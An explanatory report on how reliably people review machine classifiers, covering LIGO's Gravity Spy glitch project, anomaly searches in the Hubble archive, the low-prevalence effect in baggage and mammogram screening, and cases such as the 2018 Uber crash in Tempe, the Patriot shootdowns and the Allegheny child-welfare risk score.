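The LIGO observatory has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and at Livingston in Louisiana. They respond to changes in length of around 10⁻¹⁸ metres, so trains, thunder and faulty equipment all show up in the data. Short bursts of noise, called glitches, can hide a gravitational wave or look like one. Zevin, Jackson and colleagues (2023) count more than 1.4 million glitches up to spring 2020, against about 100 candidate gravitational waves, in *Gravity Spy*, a review of the volunteer project of that name. Sorting glitches by type helps engineers trace their causes. For example, a type that appears whenever the ground shakes is probably related to ground motion.

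Gravity Spy's software turns each glitch into pictures of its energy at each frequency over time. A neural network then uses softmax to give the glitch a probability for each class on a fixed list. Most classes are named for their shapes, such as Whistle and Koi Fish. Volunteers classify the same pictures on the website Zooniverse, where they can also choose "none of the above". Unfamiliar glitches may appear whenever engineers adjust the detectors, and the network puts them into existing classes.

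Newcomers start with two easy classes. Experts have already labeled some of the pictures they see, and volunteers who agree with the experts often enough move up a level. Each level adds more classes, as well as pictures the network is less confident about. At the top level, volunteers look through glitches that neither the network nor other volunteers could identify. In an experiment, volunteers who came up through the levels classified more glitches, and did so more accurately, than those who got every class at once.

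The team had planned to conserve the experts' labels by promoting volunteers who agreed with the network's most confident answers. They dropped the plan because some of those answers were wrong, and volunteers who answered correctly in those cases would have lost marks.

The levels give beginners the glitches that the network labels with high confidence, so a new kind that it confidently mislabels reaches the people least likely to recognise it as new. Early in the observing run that began in 2023, the network confidently labelled a new glitch "Whistle", one of the two classes that beginners learn first. Volunteers spotted the problem shortly before the scientists did.

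Only a few volunteers do the more advanced work. The median volunteer classifies two glitches, and fewer than 12% of volunteers ever post on the discussion boards, where new classes develop.

### From an odd picture to a proposal

A volunteer who sees an odd glitch can give it a hashtag and ask whether anyone has seen others like it. Finding more by eye is slow, since tens of thousands of glitches carry the label "none of the above". Gravity Spy therefore offers a similarity search, which takes one glitch and ranks the others by how closely their features match. It compares two rows of features, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

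similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

With two features, for example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1 because their values are in the same proportion, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Volunteers look at the results, check each glitch's duration and peak frequency, and save the matches in a shared collection.

The features come from the network itself, so they may barely capture what makes a new glitch different, and the volunteer may have to pick examples of the new glitch out of a mixture. That is still much less work than going through the whole archive.

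Once there are enough examples, a volunteer fills in a proposal with a name, a description, a typical picture and a link to the collection. *Discovering features in gravitational-wave data* (Soni, Berry and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a March 2019 proposal for a class called "sparrows", which are bursts about 0.2 seconds long between 25 and 40 hertz. Its collection had about 75 examples. Moderators check that the proposal is complete and the class is new. LIGO specialists then consider whether it is distinct from existing classes, how common it is and what might cause it.

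### Which proposals held up

Volunteers had drafted more than 30 proposals by 2023, but Zevin and colleagues don't report how many succeeded. These are the outcomes described in the project's papers:

| Class found by volunteers | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Paired Doves | Added after volunteers found it during early testing |
| 1080 Line and 1400 Ripple | Added after the second observing run |
| Crown (first called "sparrows") | Added after the third observing run |
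| Falcon | Too short-lived, as it occurred only during two hours in June 2017 |
| Photon Calibrator Meadow | Not added for now |
| Vibration | Accepted in 2025, six years after the proposal |

The table can't give a success rate, because the papers mostly discuss the successes.

Volunteers can correctly identify the cause of a glitch that still doesn't need its own class. In *Hunting for new glitches in LIGO data using community science*, Mackenzie, Berry and colleagues (2025) reviewed the proposal for Photon Calibrator Meadow, a glitch that looks like a field of small flames. Volunteers had read the detector's public logs and correctly suspected a fault in a calibration device. But nearly all the glitches fell within one hour, and they stopped once engineers had fixed the device. A new class would have had no further examples to find, and it would have given volunteers and the network one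 more option to choose by mistake. These glitches can be excluded by date and time instead.

In a wildlife project, the equivalent might be a single escaped llama. It belongs in the records as a llama, but there is no need to add a llama class to the model.

For the Vibration proposal, the question was how many classes to add. Volunteers had suggested three subtypes, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that these often occurred within seconds of each other. Volunteers couldn't have known this because they saw only the date of each glitch. The researchers also found that 90% of the Livingston examples coincided with thunderstorms identified from microphone data. The three subtypes were probably different effects of the same storms, so the project will add a single class.

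Vetting is slow because specialists have to look for each proposed glitch in the data, decide whether it still matters and explain any rejection to the volunteers. The project trained physics students to help, but they got busy or moved on. Meanwhile, scientists who needed labels within hours came to rely on the network's answers without waiting for the volunteers. The project has since put more of its volunteers' effort into finding new classes.

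### What retraining changed

The "sparrows", later renamed Crown, allow an unusual comparison because LIGO's own experts independently found the same noise, which they called Fast Scattering. The experts became suspicious because about 12% of the network's confident labels at Livingston were "none of the above", and many glitches labelled Scattered Light were far too short for that class.

To build a training set, the experts picked days when the ground near Livingston was shaking and took 400 glitches with the right frequency profile. The network had labelled all 400 "Scattered Light" with more than 90% confidence, so people reviewing only the labels below 90% confidence would have seen none of them. The volunteers supplied 265 examples of Crown.

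Soni and colleagues then trained one network on each set. Both networks also learned a second new class, Low-frequency Blip, which experts had found. The table shows the share of confidently labelled glitches at Livingston that fell into each of the main classes affected. All the glitches come from the same observing run.

| Class | Old network | Trained on experts' set | Trained on volunteers' set |
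|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered Light (renamed Slow Scattering) | 40.3% | 23.2% | 31.5% |
| Fast Scattering or Crown | – | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| None of the above | 12.2% | – | – |
| Tomte | 13.9% | 19.3% | 18.2% |
| Low-frequency Blip | – | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The most common type of noise at Livingston had therefore been missing from the list for the whole run. With so many examples sorted, the experts saw that Fast Scattering had two forms. One occurs with trains, storms and human activity near the site, and the other with slower ground motion, which at Livingston comes mainly from waves in the Gulf of Mexico. Tests at the sites suggested that vibrating parts were the probable source of the first form, and engineers planned to damp those parts.

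The researchers gave 100 more glitches that fitted the description of Fast Scattering to the network retrained on the experts' set, and it labelled all of them correctly. This was an easy test, because they had chosen the 100 by much the same rule as the training examples. For a better test, they relabelled a fifth of all the data and checked which labels changed. At Livingston 42% changed, compared with 11% at Hanford, where Fast Scattering is rare. Most of the changes were expected, but some glitches at Hanford also went from Extremely Loud to Slow Scattering. The researchers looked at examples of these and confirmed that the new label was right.

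The network's overall confidence had hardly changed, even though many of its labels had, so nobody could have told from the confidence percentages that the old labels were worse.

Relabelling also matters for anyone who tracks counts over time. The share of glitches labelled Scattered Light fell from 40% to 23% without any change in the detector. If a wildlife project adds "raccoon" in June, its fox count may drop in July even though the number of foxes hasn't changed. The project should run the new model on its old pictures too, and record which version produced each label.

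The two networks mostly agreed, but the volunteers' version labelled about 14% of Fast Scattering as Slow Scattering. Most of the volunteers' examples came from a single month, just before the observing run, because Zooniverse had shown them those glitches first. Those glitches were quieter than many later ones, so the network learned a quiet version of the class and misclassified the loud ones. A project can easily make this mistake if it defines a class from the first few sightings, for example by training a classifier to recognise raccoons using images from one camera in summer. The project could wait to add the class until it has examples from several sites and seasons, or add it early and plan to retrain.

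For this run, the researchers also removed "none of the above" from the network's list because its examples had little in common. Volunteers still needed the option, and the researchers planned to restore it to the network's list for later runs. Even with such a class, a network learns only what past unusual examples looked like and may not recognise a new kind. When Photon Calibrator Meadow appeared in 2024, the network put most examples into two existing classes, Extremely Loud and Fast Scattering, one of which people had only recently taught it.

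### Which few hundred pictures to label

Most projects don't have thousands of volunteers. An ecologist who can label only 300 pictures has to decide which ones will improve the model most. This problem is known as active learning.

*Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes labelling camera-trap pictures in rounds, including pictures of species missing from the model's list. In each round, the model kept the labels it was confident in, people labelled the remaining pictures, and the model was retrained on both sets of labels. The paper reports about 90% accuracy with about a fifth of the human labels that existing methods needed. This reduction in human labels depends on the model having low confidence in its labels for new species. If the model labels a raccoon, a species not on its list, as a fox with 94% confidence and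 keeps that label, it will be retrained on the mistake.

Another option is to have the ecologist label the pictures that a detector rates as most unfamiliar. Most of these may show new animals, and the ecologist would then keep answering "none of these." Those answers give the detector some useful training, but they teach the classifier nothing about boars in snow and don't teach either model to tell a strange boar from a new animal.

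Bai and colleagues, whose annotators could choose "none of these", addressed this in later work. *AHA* (Bai, Zhang and Nowak, 2024) uses a kind of binary search to find the part of the ranking where unfamiliar-looking examples of known classes are about as common as examples of new classes, and collects most of the labels there. Suppose the ecologist labels ten pictures halfway up the ranking and finds eight snowy boars and two raccoons. She then tries higher up, and if she finds nine raccoons and one boar there, she moves back down. Ten labels can give a misleading picture of the mix, so the method allows for some moves in the wrong direction.

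With a few hundred labels, this method was better than earlier ones at both classifying changed inputs and detecting new classes. The earlier methods used no human labels, so part of the gain came from having any labels at all. A raccoon that scores like an ordinary fox would rank low, outside the range chosen for labeling.

### Three strange discs and a hundred million pictures

O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, started with even less. They wanted more examples of edge-on protoplanetary discs, of which astronomers know very few. These are discs of dust around young stars that look like a butterfly or a hamburger from the side. The researchers began with three pictures of such discs and 128 of ordinary things in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, such as single galaxies, star fields and image faults.

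AnomalyMatch (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) is a classifier with two classes, "anomaly" and "normal", that learns from unlabelled pictures as well as labelled ones. The network first classifies a slightly altered copy of each unlabelled picture, for example one flipped left to right. If its confidence in either class is above a threshold such as 95%, that class becomes the picture's label. Training then pushes the network to give the same answer for a heavily distorted copy.

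After each round of training, the software ranks the unlabelled pictures and shows the highest-scoring ones to an expert, who marks each as an anomaly or normal. These labels go into the next round. O'Ryan and Gómez repeated this until they had 1,400 labelled pictures, 375 of them anomalies.

The network found other kinds of object because it had learned something broader than "disc". Trained to separate three odd shapes from ordinary galaxies, it also gave high scores to colliding galaxies and gravitational lenses. The researchers marked these as anomalies, and the next round found more of them. Marking them as normal would have kept the search on discs. By the end, nearly half of the labelled anomalies were galaxy mergers.

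CERN Courier's *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026), by the same two researchers, says the model found five lensed quasars without any in its training set. A lensed quasar is a distant bright source that a galaxy's gravity has split into several images. Their full paper instead says the model found one without help, and the other four after they had added that one to the training set. In both accounts, the model found the first without having been trained on any lensed quasars, though these look somewhat like the lenses and mergers it was learning.

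The trained model ranked all 99.6 million pictures in about two and a half days. The researchers took the top 5,000, removed repeated views of the same objects and were left with 1,339. O'Ryan classified these by eye and by searching the literature. He judged 163 to be ordinary, which leaves 1,176 anomalies.

ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) gives higher figures, with more than 1,300 true anomalies, over 800 of them new. In the paper, 811 of the 1,339 objects were missing from the literature, but its breakdown shows that about 100 of those were ordinary. Probably 700 to 750 of the anomalies are therefore new, depending on which of the paper's counts one uses. Many are only candidates, such as the 86 new lenses, which still need modelling or further observations. The search found no new protoplanetary discs, partly because Hubble rarely photographs them by accident.

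### Why nobody knows how many it missed

The 5,000 pictures were 0.005% of the archive. About 88% of the distinct objects among them were anomalies, so the archive clearly contains more, and there may be many just below the cut-off.

Other anomalies may be much further down the ranking. O'Ryan and Gómez say that types of anomaly whose shapes differ fundamentally from the training examples "would likely be missed". Large galaxies that filled the frame also got low scores, because little of their shape was visible.

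A test on galaxies that volunteers had already classified shows how this happens. Gómez and colleagues counted a galaxy as odd if at least 90% of volunteers had called it odd. Starting with labelled pictures of 200 odd galaxies and 200 normal ones, AnomalyMatch gave 112 of the roughly 700 remaining odd galaxies a score below 0.2. Ring galaxies were a clear example, probably because the labelled pictures included none. An expert who looks only at the top of the ranking never sees or labels a ring galaxy, so the next version of the model is no more likely to rank them highly.

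Starting with more examples also helped. When the model had 200 anomalous galaxies to learn from, about 210 of its top 1,000 were anomalous, compared with about 105 when it had six. The model performed much better when the anomalies were a single kind of everyday object, such as hourglasses. Five examples can show what an hourglass looks like, but galaxies can be anomalous in too many ways for five examples to cover.

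A random audit would reveal missed anomalies only if they were common. If someone checked 3,000 random Hubble pictures and found no anomalies, the true share could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 100,000 pictures. It would take less work to leave known examples of many rare kinds out of training and see where the model ranks them. AnomalyMatch's users can also look at pictures with middling or very low scores, and labelling some of these in each round could bring missed kinds into the training data.

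### When the labels are wrong

Gómez and colleagues assumed in their tests that people label every picture correctly, and they expect worse results in practice. One reason is that the model learns quickly. Once an expert marks one or two examples of an image fault as normal, similar faults drop down the ranking. This is useful for faults, but if the expert mistakenly marked a rare galaxy as normal, similar galaxies might drop out of view just as fast. O'Ryan did the final classification alone, so nobody else would have noticed if he tended to overlook a certain kind of object.

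In Gravity Spy, some wrong labels come from the network. The project combines the network's confidence with volunteers' answers and can add a glitch to the training set if the combined score is high enough. Suppose the cut-off is 95%, the network gives a new kind of glitch a 90% probability of being a Whistle, and a beginner agrees. If her "Whistle" answers have a likelihood ratio of 8, the odds become 9 × 8, or 72 to 1 (about 99%), and the glitch becomes a training example of a Whistle. Her answer alone would not reach the cut-off, so more people would have to look. Zevin and colleagues accept that some of the training labels are probably wrong. Labels used to train the next network should rest on people's answers alone, though the network's probability is useful for deciding what to record today.

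People can also all make the same mistake. If none of a project's volunteers has heard of raccoon dogs, they may all label them as raccoons, and a majority vote will confirm the wrong label. The retrained model then makes the same error. Because the model and the volunteers now agree, a chart of their disagreements won't reveal the error, and neither will a held-out test set that the same volunteers labelled.

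Finding such an error takes evidence that doesn't come from looking at the same pictures. LIGO's seismometers recorded the shaking when a train passed the Livingston detector on 17 February 2020, and both networks showed a burst of the new glitch at the same time. That was good evidence that Crown and Fast Scattering were the same noise, with a physical cause. A wildlife project could send a few of its "raccoon" pictures to a mammal specialist who hasn't seen the volunteers' labels, or collect hair near the camera for a DNA test.

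## How reliable review is when targets are rare or time is short

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain the target. A reviewer who recognises every raccoon in a test may still miss one that appears after a thousand foxes. Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, and so are a good classifier's errors, so reviewers often work in conditions where they are more likely to miss their targets.

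### Rare weapons and rare cancers

The best-known demonstration that people often miss rare targets is *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005). Volunteers did a simulated airport baggage screening task, with targets in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Older experiments had already shown that people are bad at vigilance, which means watching for an occasional signal over a long period. But *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments were brief, so anyone whose attention wandered could miss one. People also miss targets in baggage images, even though each image stays on the screen until the searcher dismisses it.

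Professional screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of images. Banned objects were rare in all but the fourth set. Screeners detected a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again. Practice could explain some of that lasting improvement, since the fifth set came last.

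The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening workload at a US hospital. Fourteen radiologists shared this work, and none reported recognising a planted case. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had cancer, and 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half did. In the session, all six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight.

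The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, and Evans and colleagues argue that they should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The study also couldn't rule out that the clinic had more interruptions or time pressure.

The effect also applies to each kind of target separately. In a mobile game called Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Mitroff and Biggs, who analysed the game in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, point to a medical equivalent. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but one sign of it,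 architectural distortion, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Similarly, new animals might make up 5% of a wildlife project's pictures while otters appear in one picture in 5,000.

### Stopping early or wanting more evidence

One explanation for the effect is that people change their criterion, meaning how much evidence they want before saying yes. Another is that they stop looking sooner. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms and increase misses, whereas stopping early mainly increases misses.

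People's criterion for reporting a target shifts with how common targets are. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) cites an experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People made more false alarms, the reverse of what happens when targets are rare. Their frequent "yes" answers didn't get faster, so the change wasn't just a habit of quickly giving the usual answer.

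*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look directly at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. In radiology, more than a third of missed cancers are in areas the radiologist never looked at directly, according to studies cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

The hospital figures allow a rough check on whether a change of criterion is enough. Signal detection theory measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, whatever their criterion, as

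d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. In the session, radiologists found 88% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases, so d′ is about 1.8. In the clinic they found 70% and raised false alarms on 20%, which gives about 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, a false alarm rate of 20% would have come with about 17% of cancers missed, not 30%. So the radiologists seem to have told the cases apart less well in the clinic, as they would if they had searched less thoroughly. But there were only 50 healthy cases, and the difference in false alarms could be due to chance. An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues also found that prevalence didn't change radiologists' overall ability to separate cancers from healthy cases.

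In some simple tasks, a few misses happen because people see the target but press the usual "no" key out of habit. They correct themselves if the program lets them change their last answer, so an undo button is an easy way to recover some of these misses on a review screen.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to apply a label too broadly. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that people asked to pick out blue dots began calling purple dots blue as the blue ones became scarce. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) examines the role of feedback in both effects. A project should therefore check whether its own reviewers miss rare cases or apply the label too broadly, especially for a loosely defined answer such as "none of these".

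### Planting test images

Airports use software called Threat Image Projection to add a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Once the screener reports it, the software displays a message that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

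The share of planted items that a screener finds estimates her detection rate. Real bags can't provide this estimate, because nobody learns of the guns she misses. But planting also makes targets more common, which changes the detection rate being measured. In the hospital study, the planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Those figures imply roughly 7,000 real mammograms with about 21 cancers, so around 70% of the cancers the radiologists could have found were planted. Evans and colleagues thought the rise was too small to affect the results, but a project that plants more heavily will overestimate its detection rate on days without planted cases.

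The higher prevalence also helps reviewers find targets. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which contained a T. Students found more of these Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 screens that all contained a T and were followed by feedback. A later experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

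However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often on the extra screens. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew people's gaze towards similar shapes, but people didn't inspect more items or become more willing to report a target. This is a serious limitation for unfamiliar inputs, because an ecologist can plant raccoons, which should help reviewers find them, but she can't plant an animal that nobody has thought of. Planting many different animals may help more than planting one kind repeatedly, though the experiments didn't test this.

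Planting known examples is most practical in audits. In the earlier example of a detector applied to 10,000 inputs, sorting made targets more common for the reviewer, who saw flagged cases of which 14% were unfamiliar. It made them rarer for the auditor, whose batch of 443 unflagged cases contained only about two unfamiliar ones. Adding 47 known examples would raise prevalence in her batch to 10%. If she finds 38 of the 47, her detection rate is about 81%, give or take 11 points. If she also finds two unfamiliar cases that weren't planted, the estimated total of such cases in the batch is between two and three. The project has to tag the planted pictures so that they don't end up in its animal counts.

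Other evidence on planting targets is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. Only short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each case.

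Most simpler remedies have failed to remove the effect. Becker and colleagues list unsuccessful experiments that made people wait before answering, showed them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at, or split the display in two. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove the effect, but only by making them pick something every time. The effect came back when people then had to say whether the item they had picked was a target.

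### Watching a model that is usually right

When reviewers check a classifier's labels, the targets are the wrong labels, which become rarer as the classifier improves. Suppose reviewers miss wrong labels at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed targets. If the model mislabels 10% of pictures, they would catch 84% of the errors and leave 1.6% of pictures mislabeled. If it mislabels 1%, they would catch 70% and leave 0.3%. Fewer errors remain with the second model, but reviewers with the same knowledge and effort catch a smaller share of them.

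This decline may not show up in pilot studies. To measure a correction rate with reasonable precision, a project needs about 100 model errors, and the easy way to get them is to fill the test with difficult cases. Reviewers then see errors far more often than they will in normal work, so their measured correction rate will probably be too high. A more realistic trial would mix the known errors into ordinary work, as the hospital study did.

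A live task is harder still, because the reviewer can't go back. In an experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched simulated security cameras for two hours, with four one-minute views of a building's interior on screen at a time. People missed about 45% of the threats when only two appeared in the two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013). The researchers also proposed adding simulated threats to this task. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* found that people missed even very dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare.

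*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders now worry about the same problem in staff who monitor AI. They fear that staff will stop noticing errors by models that are right most of the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that developers leave almost all oversight to users without giving them the means to do it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills they need. This position paper draws on earlier research into automation, so it doesn't measure how quickly people supervising AI agents lose those skills.

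The heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues is more direct evidence, since few participants noticed that the AI had deteriorated. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, takes it as a warning about oversight in general. But the AI's errors quickly became common, so the trial did not test vigilance over rare errors. A reviewer who has seen one error in the past month may be even less alert, but measuring that would take a much longer study.

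### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, and the figures below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

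| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
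| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software could classify objects as pedestrians, but it never gave the woman that label. The wrong labels were so harmful because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the label. Each time, it treated the woman as a new object with no history of movement, although she had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. The software also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

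The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to give the operator time to act. It did not alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The operator was looking down for most of that time, from about six seconds before impact until about one second before it. A phone account in her name streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put her phone.

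The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about what it called automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Uber had removed the second employee from its test cars some months before the crash. It seldom reviewed video from the cameras pointed at its operators, although occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones.

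She had mostly stopped searching, so her case isn't strictly an example of the low-prevalence effect, in which people search for rare targets but fail to see them. Planted test images wouldn't be easy to use on a public road, but a camera that detects when an operator looks away could have warned her or her supervisor on an earlier trip.

The car could also have been safer without better human supervision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber left the factory system on and let its own software brake immediately. It also made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed, so the car could react to the object's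 movement before settling whether it was a person or a bicycle.

### Petrov and the Patriot crews

Stanislav Petrov famously overrode a warning system on 26 September 1983. He was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he explained that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had picked up nothing even after several minutes. He also said he was never certain that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

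Twenty years later, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that, because of the way the plane was flying, the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet, which the system had taken for a ballistic missile.

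The Patriot crew had few ways to correct the error, and the Tornado's crew had none. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic query, and the inquiry thought that its identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew knew less about the surrounding airspace than they should have. They had about a minute to decide, with the apparent missile coming towards them. According to the inquiry, their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change.

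A 2005 report by the US Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about the system as a whole. Patriot was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The board recommended involving operators more, and changing the software, displays and training to make that possible. However, the same rapid response had worked against real missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so.

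### What a famous case can prove

Petrov was right, but his case is little evidence of how often people in his position would be right. One correct override out of one gives a correction rate of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 100%. An officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have had the same record that night. We would also need to know how the officer responded to real attacks to tell good judgement from a habit of dismissing alarms, but no real attacks occurred.

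It isn't clear what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have considered a nuclear strike on the evidence of a single warning system. Russia had an interest in saying so, but if this was true, a strike would also have depended on other people and sensors.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Dramatic saves get made into films, but nobody records how often operators dismiss routine false alarms. Inquiries into disasters sometimes estimate how many chances for error there were. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot units, so the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, the two shootdowns, which killed three people, would be an error rate of one in a million.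 That rate describes the crews and the system together, so it doesn't show how many wrong classifications the crews caught.

Inquiries are more useful for showing how review can fail. Tempe is enough to disprove the assumption that a person in the driver's seat will be watching, and its timeline shows that the alarm came too late to help even someone who was. The three cases also differ in ways that matter when setting up review:

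- **Time.** Petrov had minutes, the Patriot crew about one minute and the Tempe operator a few seconds. A few seconds can be enough for someone who is already watching, but not for someone who first has to work out what is happening.
- **Independent information.** Ground radar gave Petrov evidence that didn't come from the satellites. The Patriot crew mostly had the system's own classification and an unanswered query. The Tempe operator had a clear view of the road, but she wasn't looking at it.
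- **Practice.** Petrov was an engineer who knew the satellite system's weaknesses. The Patriot crew's training had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The Tempe operator had practised with dummy pedestrians on a closed course, followed by months of trips on which she rarely needed to act.
- **The cost of each error.** Petrov could expect confirmation or silence from the radar within minutes, while a wrong report of an attack might have been irreversible. The Patriot crew believed that waiting could kill them. In Tempe, an unnecessary stop would have cost far less than a missed pedestrian, yet the software was designed to hold back.

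Most of these conditions are favorable in a wildlife project. An ecologist can leave a strange picture until tomorrow, ask a colleague or check the next frame, and a wrong label rarely hurts anyone. Her main difficulty is that raccoons are rare. For a live system that needs an answer within seconds, designers should first look for an automatic response that is safe whichever label is right, such as slowing down, and use human review as an additional safeguard.

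## How reliable review is in decisions about people

Public agencies use models to help decide which families to investigate, which defendants to jail before trial and whether two photographs show the same person. People can lose their children or their freedom because of a mistake, so agencies usually leave the final decision to a person. That person's decisions are harder to check than an ecologist's, because the right answer often depends on later events and sometimes nobody learns it.

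### A risk score with missing records

Some of the best evidence that reviewers can make up for a model's errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether each report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that shows a risk score from 1 to 20. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from the home, and another the chance that someone will report the child again. The screen shows the highest score for any child in the report. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and call workers need a supervisor's approval to decline it.

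The county later discovered that a software fault had made some database queries return zeros instead of the real values, so the model could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see. They used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch, leaving out those that the law required staff to investigate.

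If workers had followed the tool blindly, they would have investigated cases with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not that score was correct. They did not. These are the approximate results for displayed scores of 11 to 15:

| Displayed score | Cases investigated | Investigations that led to a welfare case |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | 30% | 15% |

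The last column matters because the recalculated score is only the model's estimate. Social workers who visited the families opened a case far more often when the original score had been too low, so the call workers had good reason to worry about those families.

Workers did less well with scores that were too high, an error that can lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Below the highest scores, they hardly distinguished inflated scores from correct ones.

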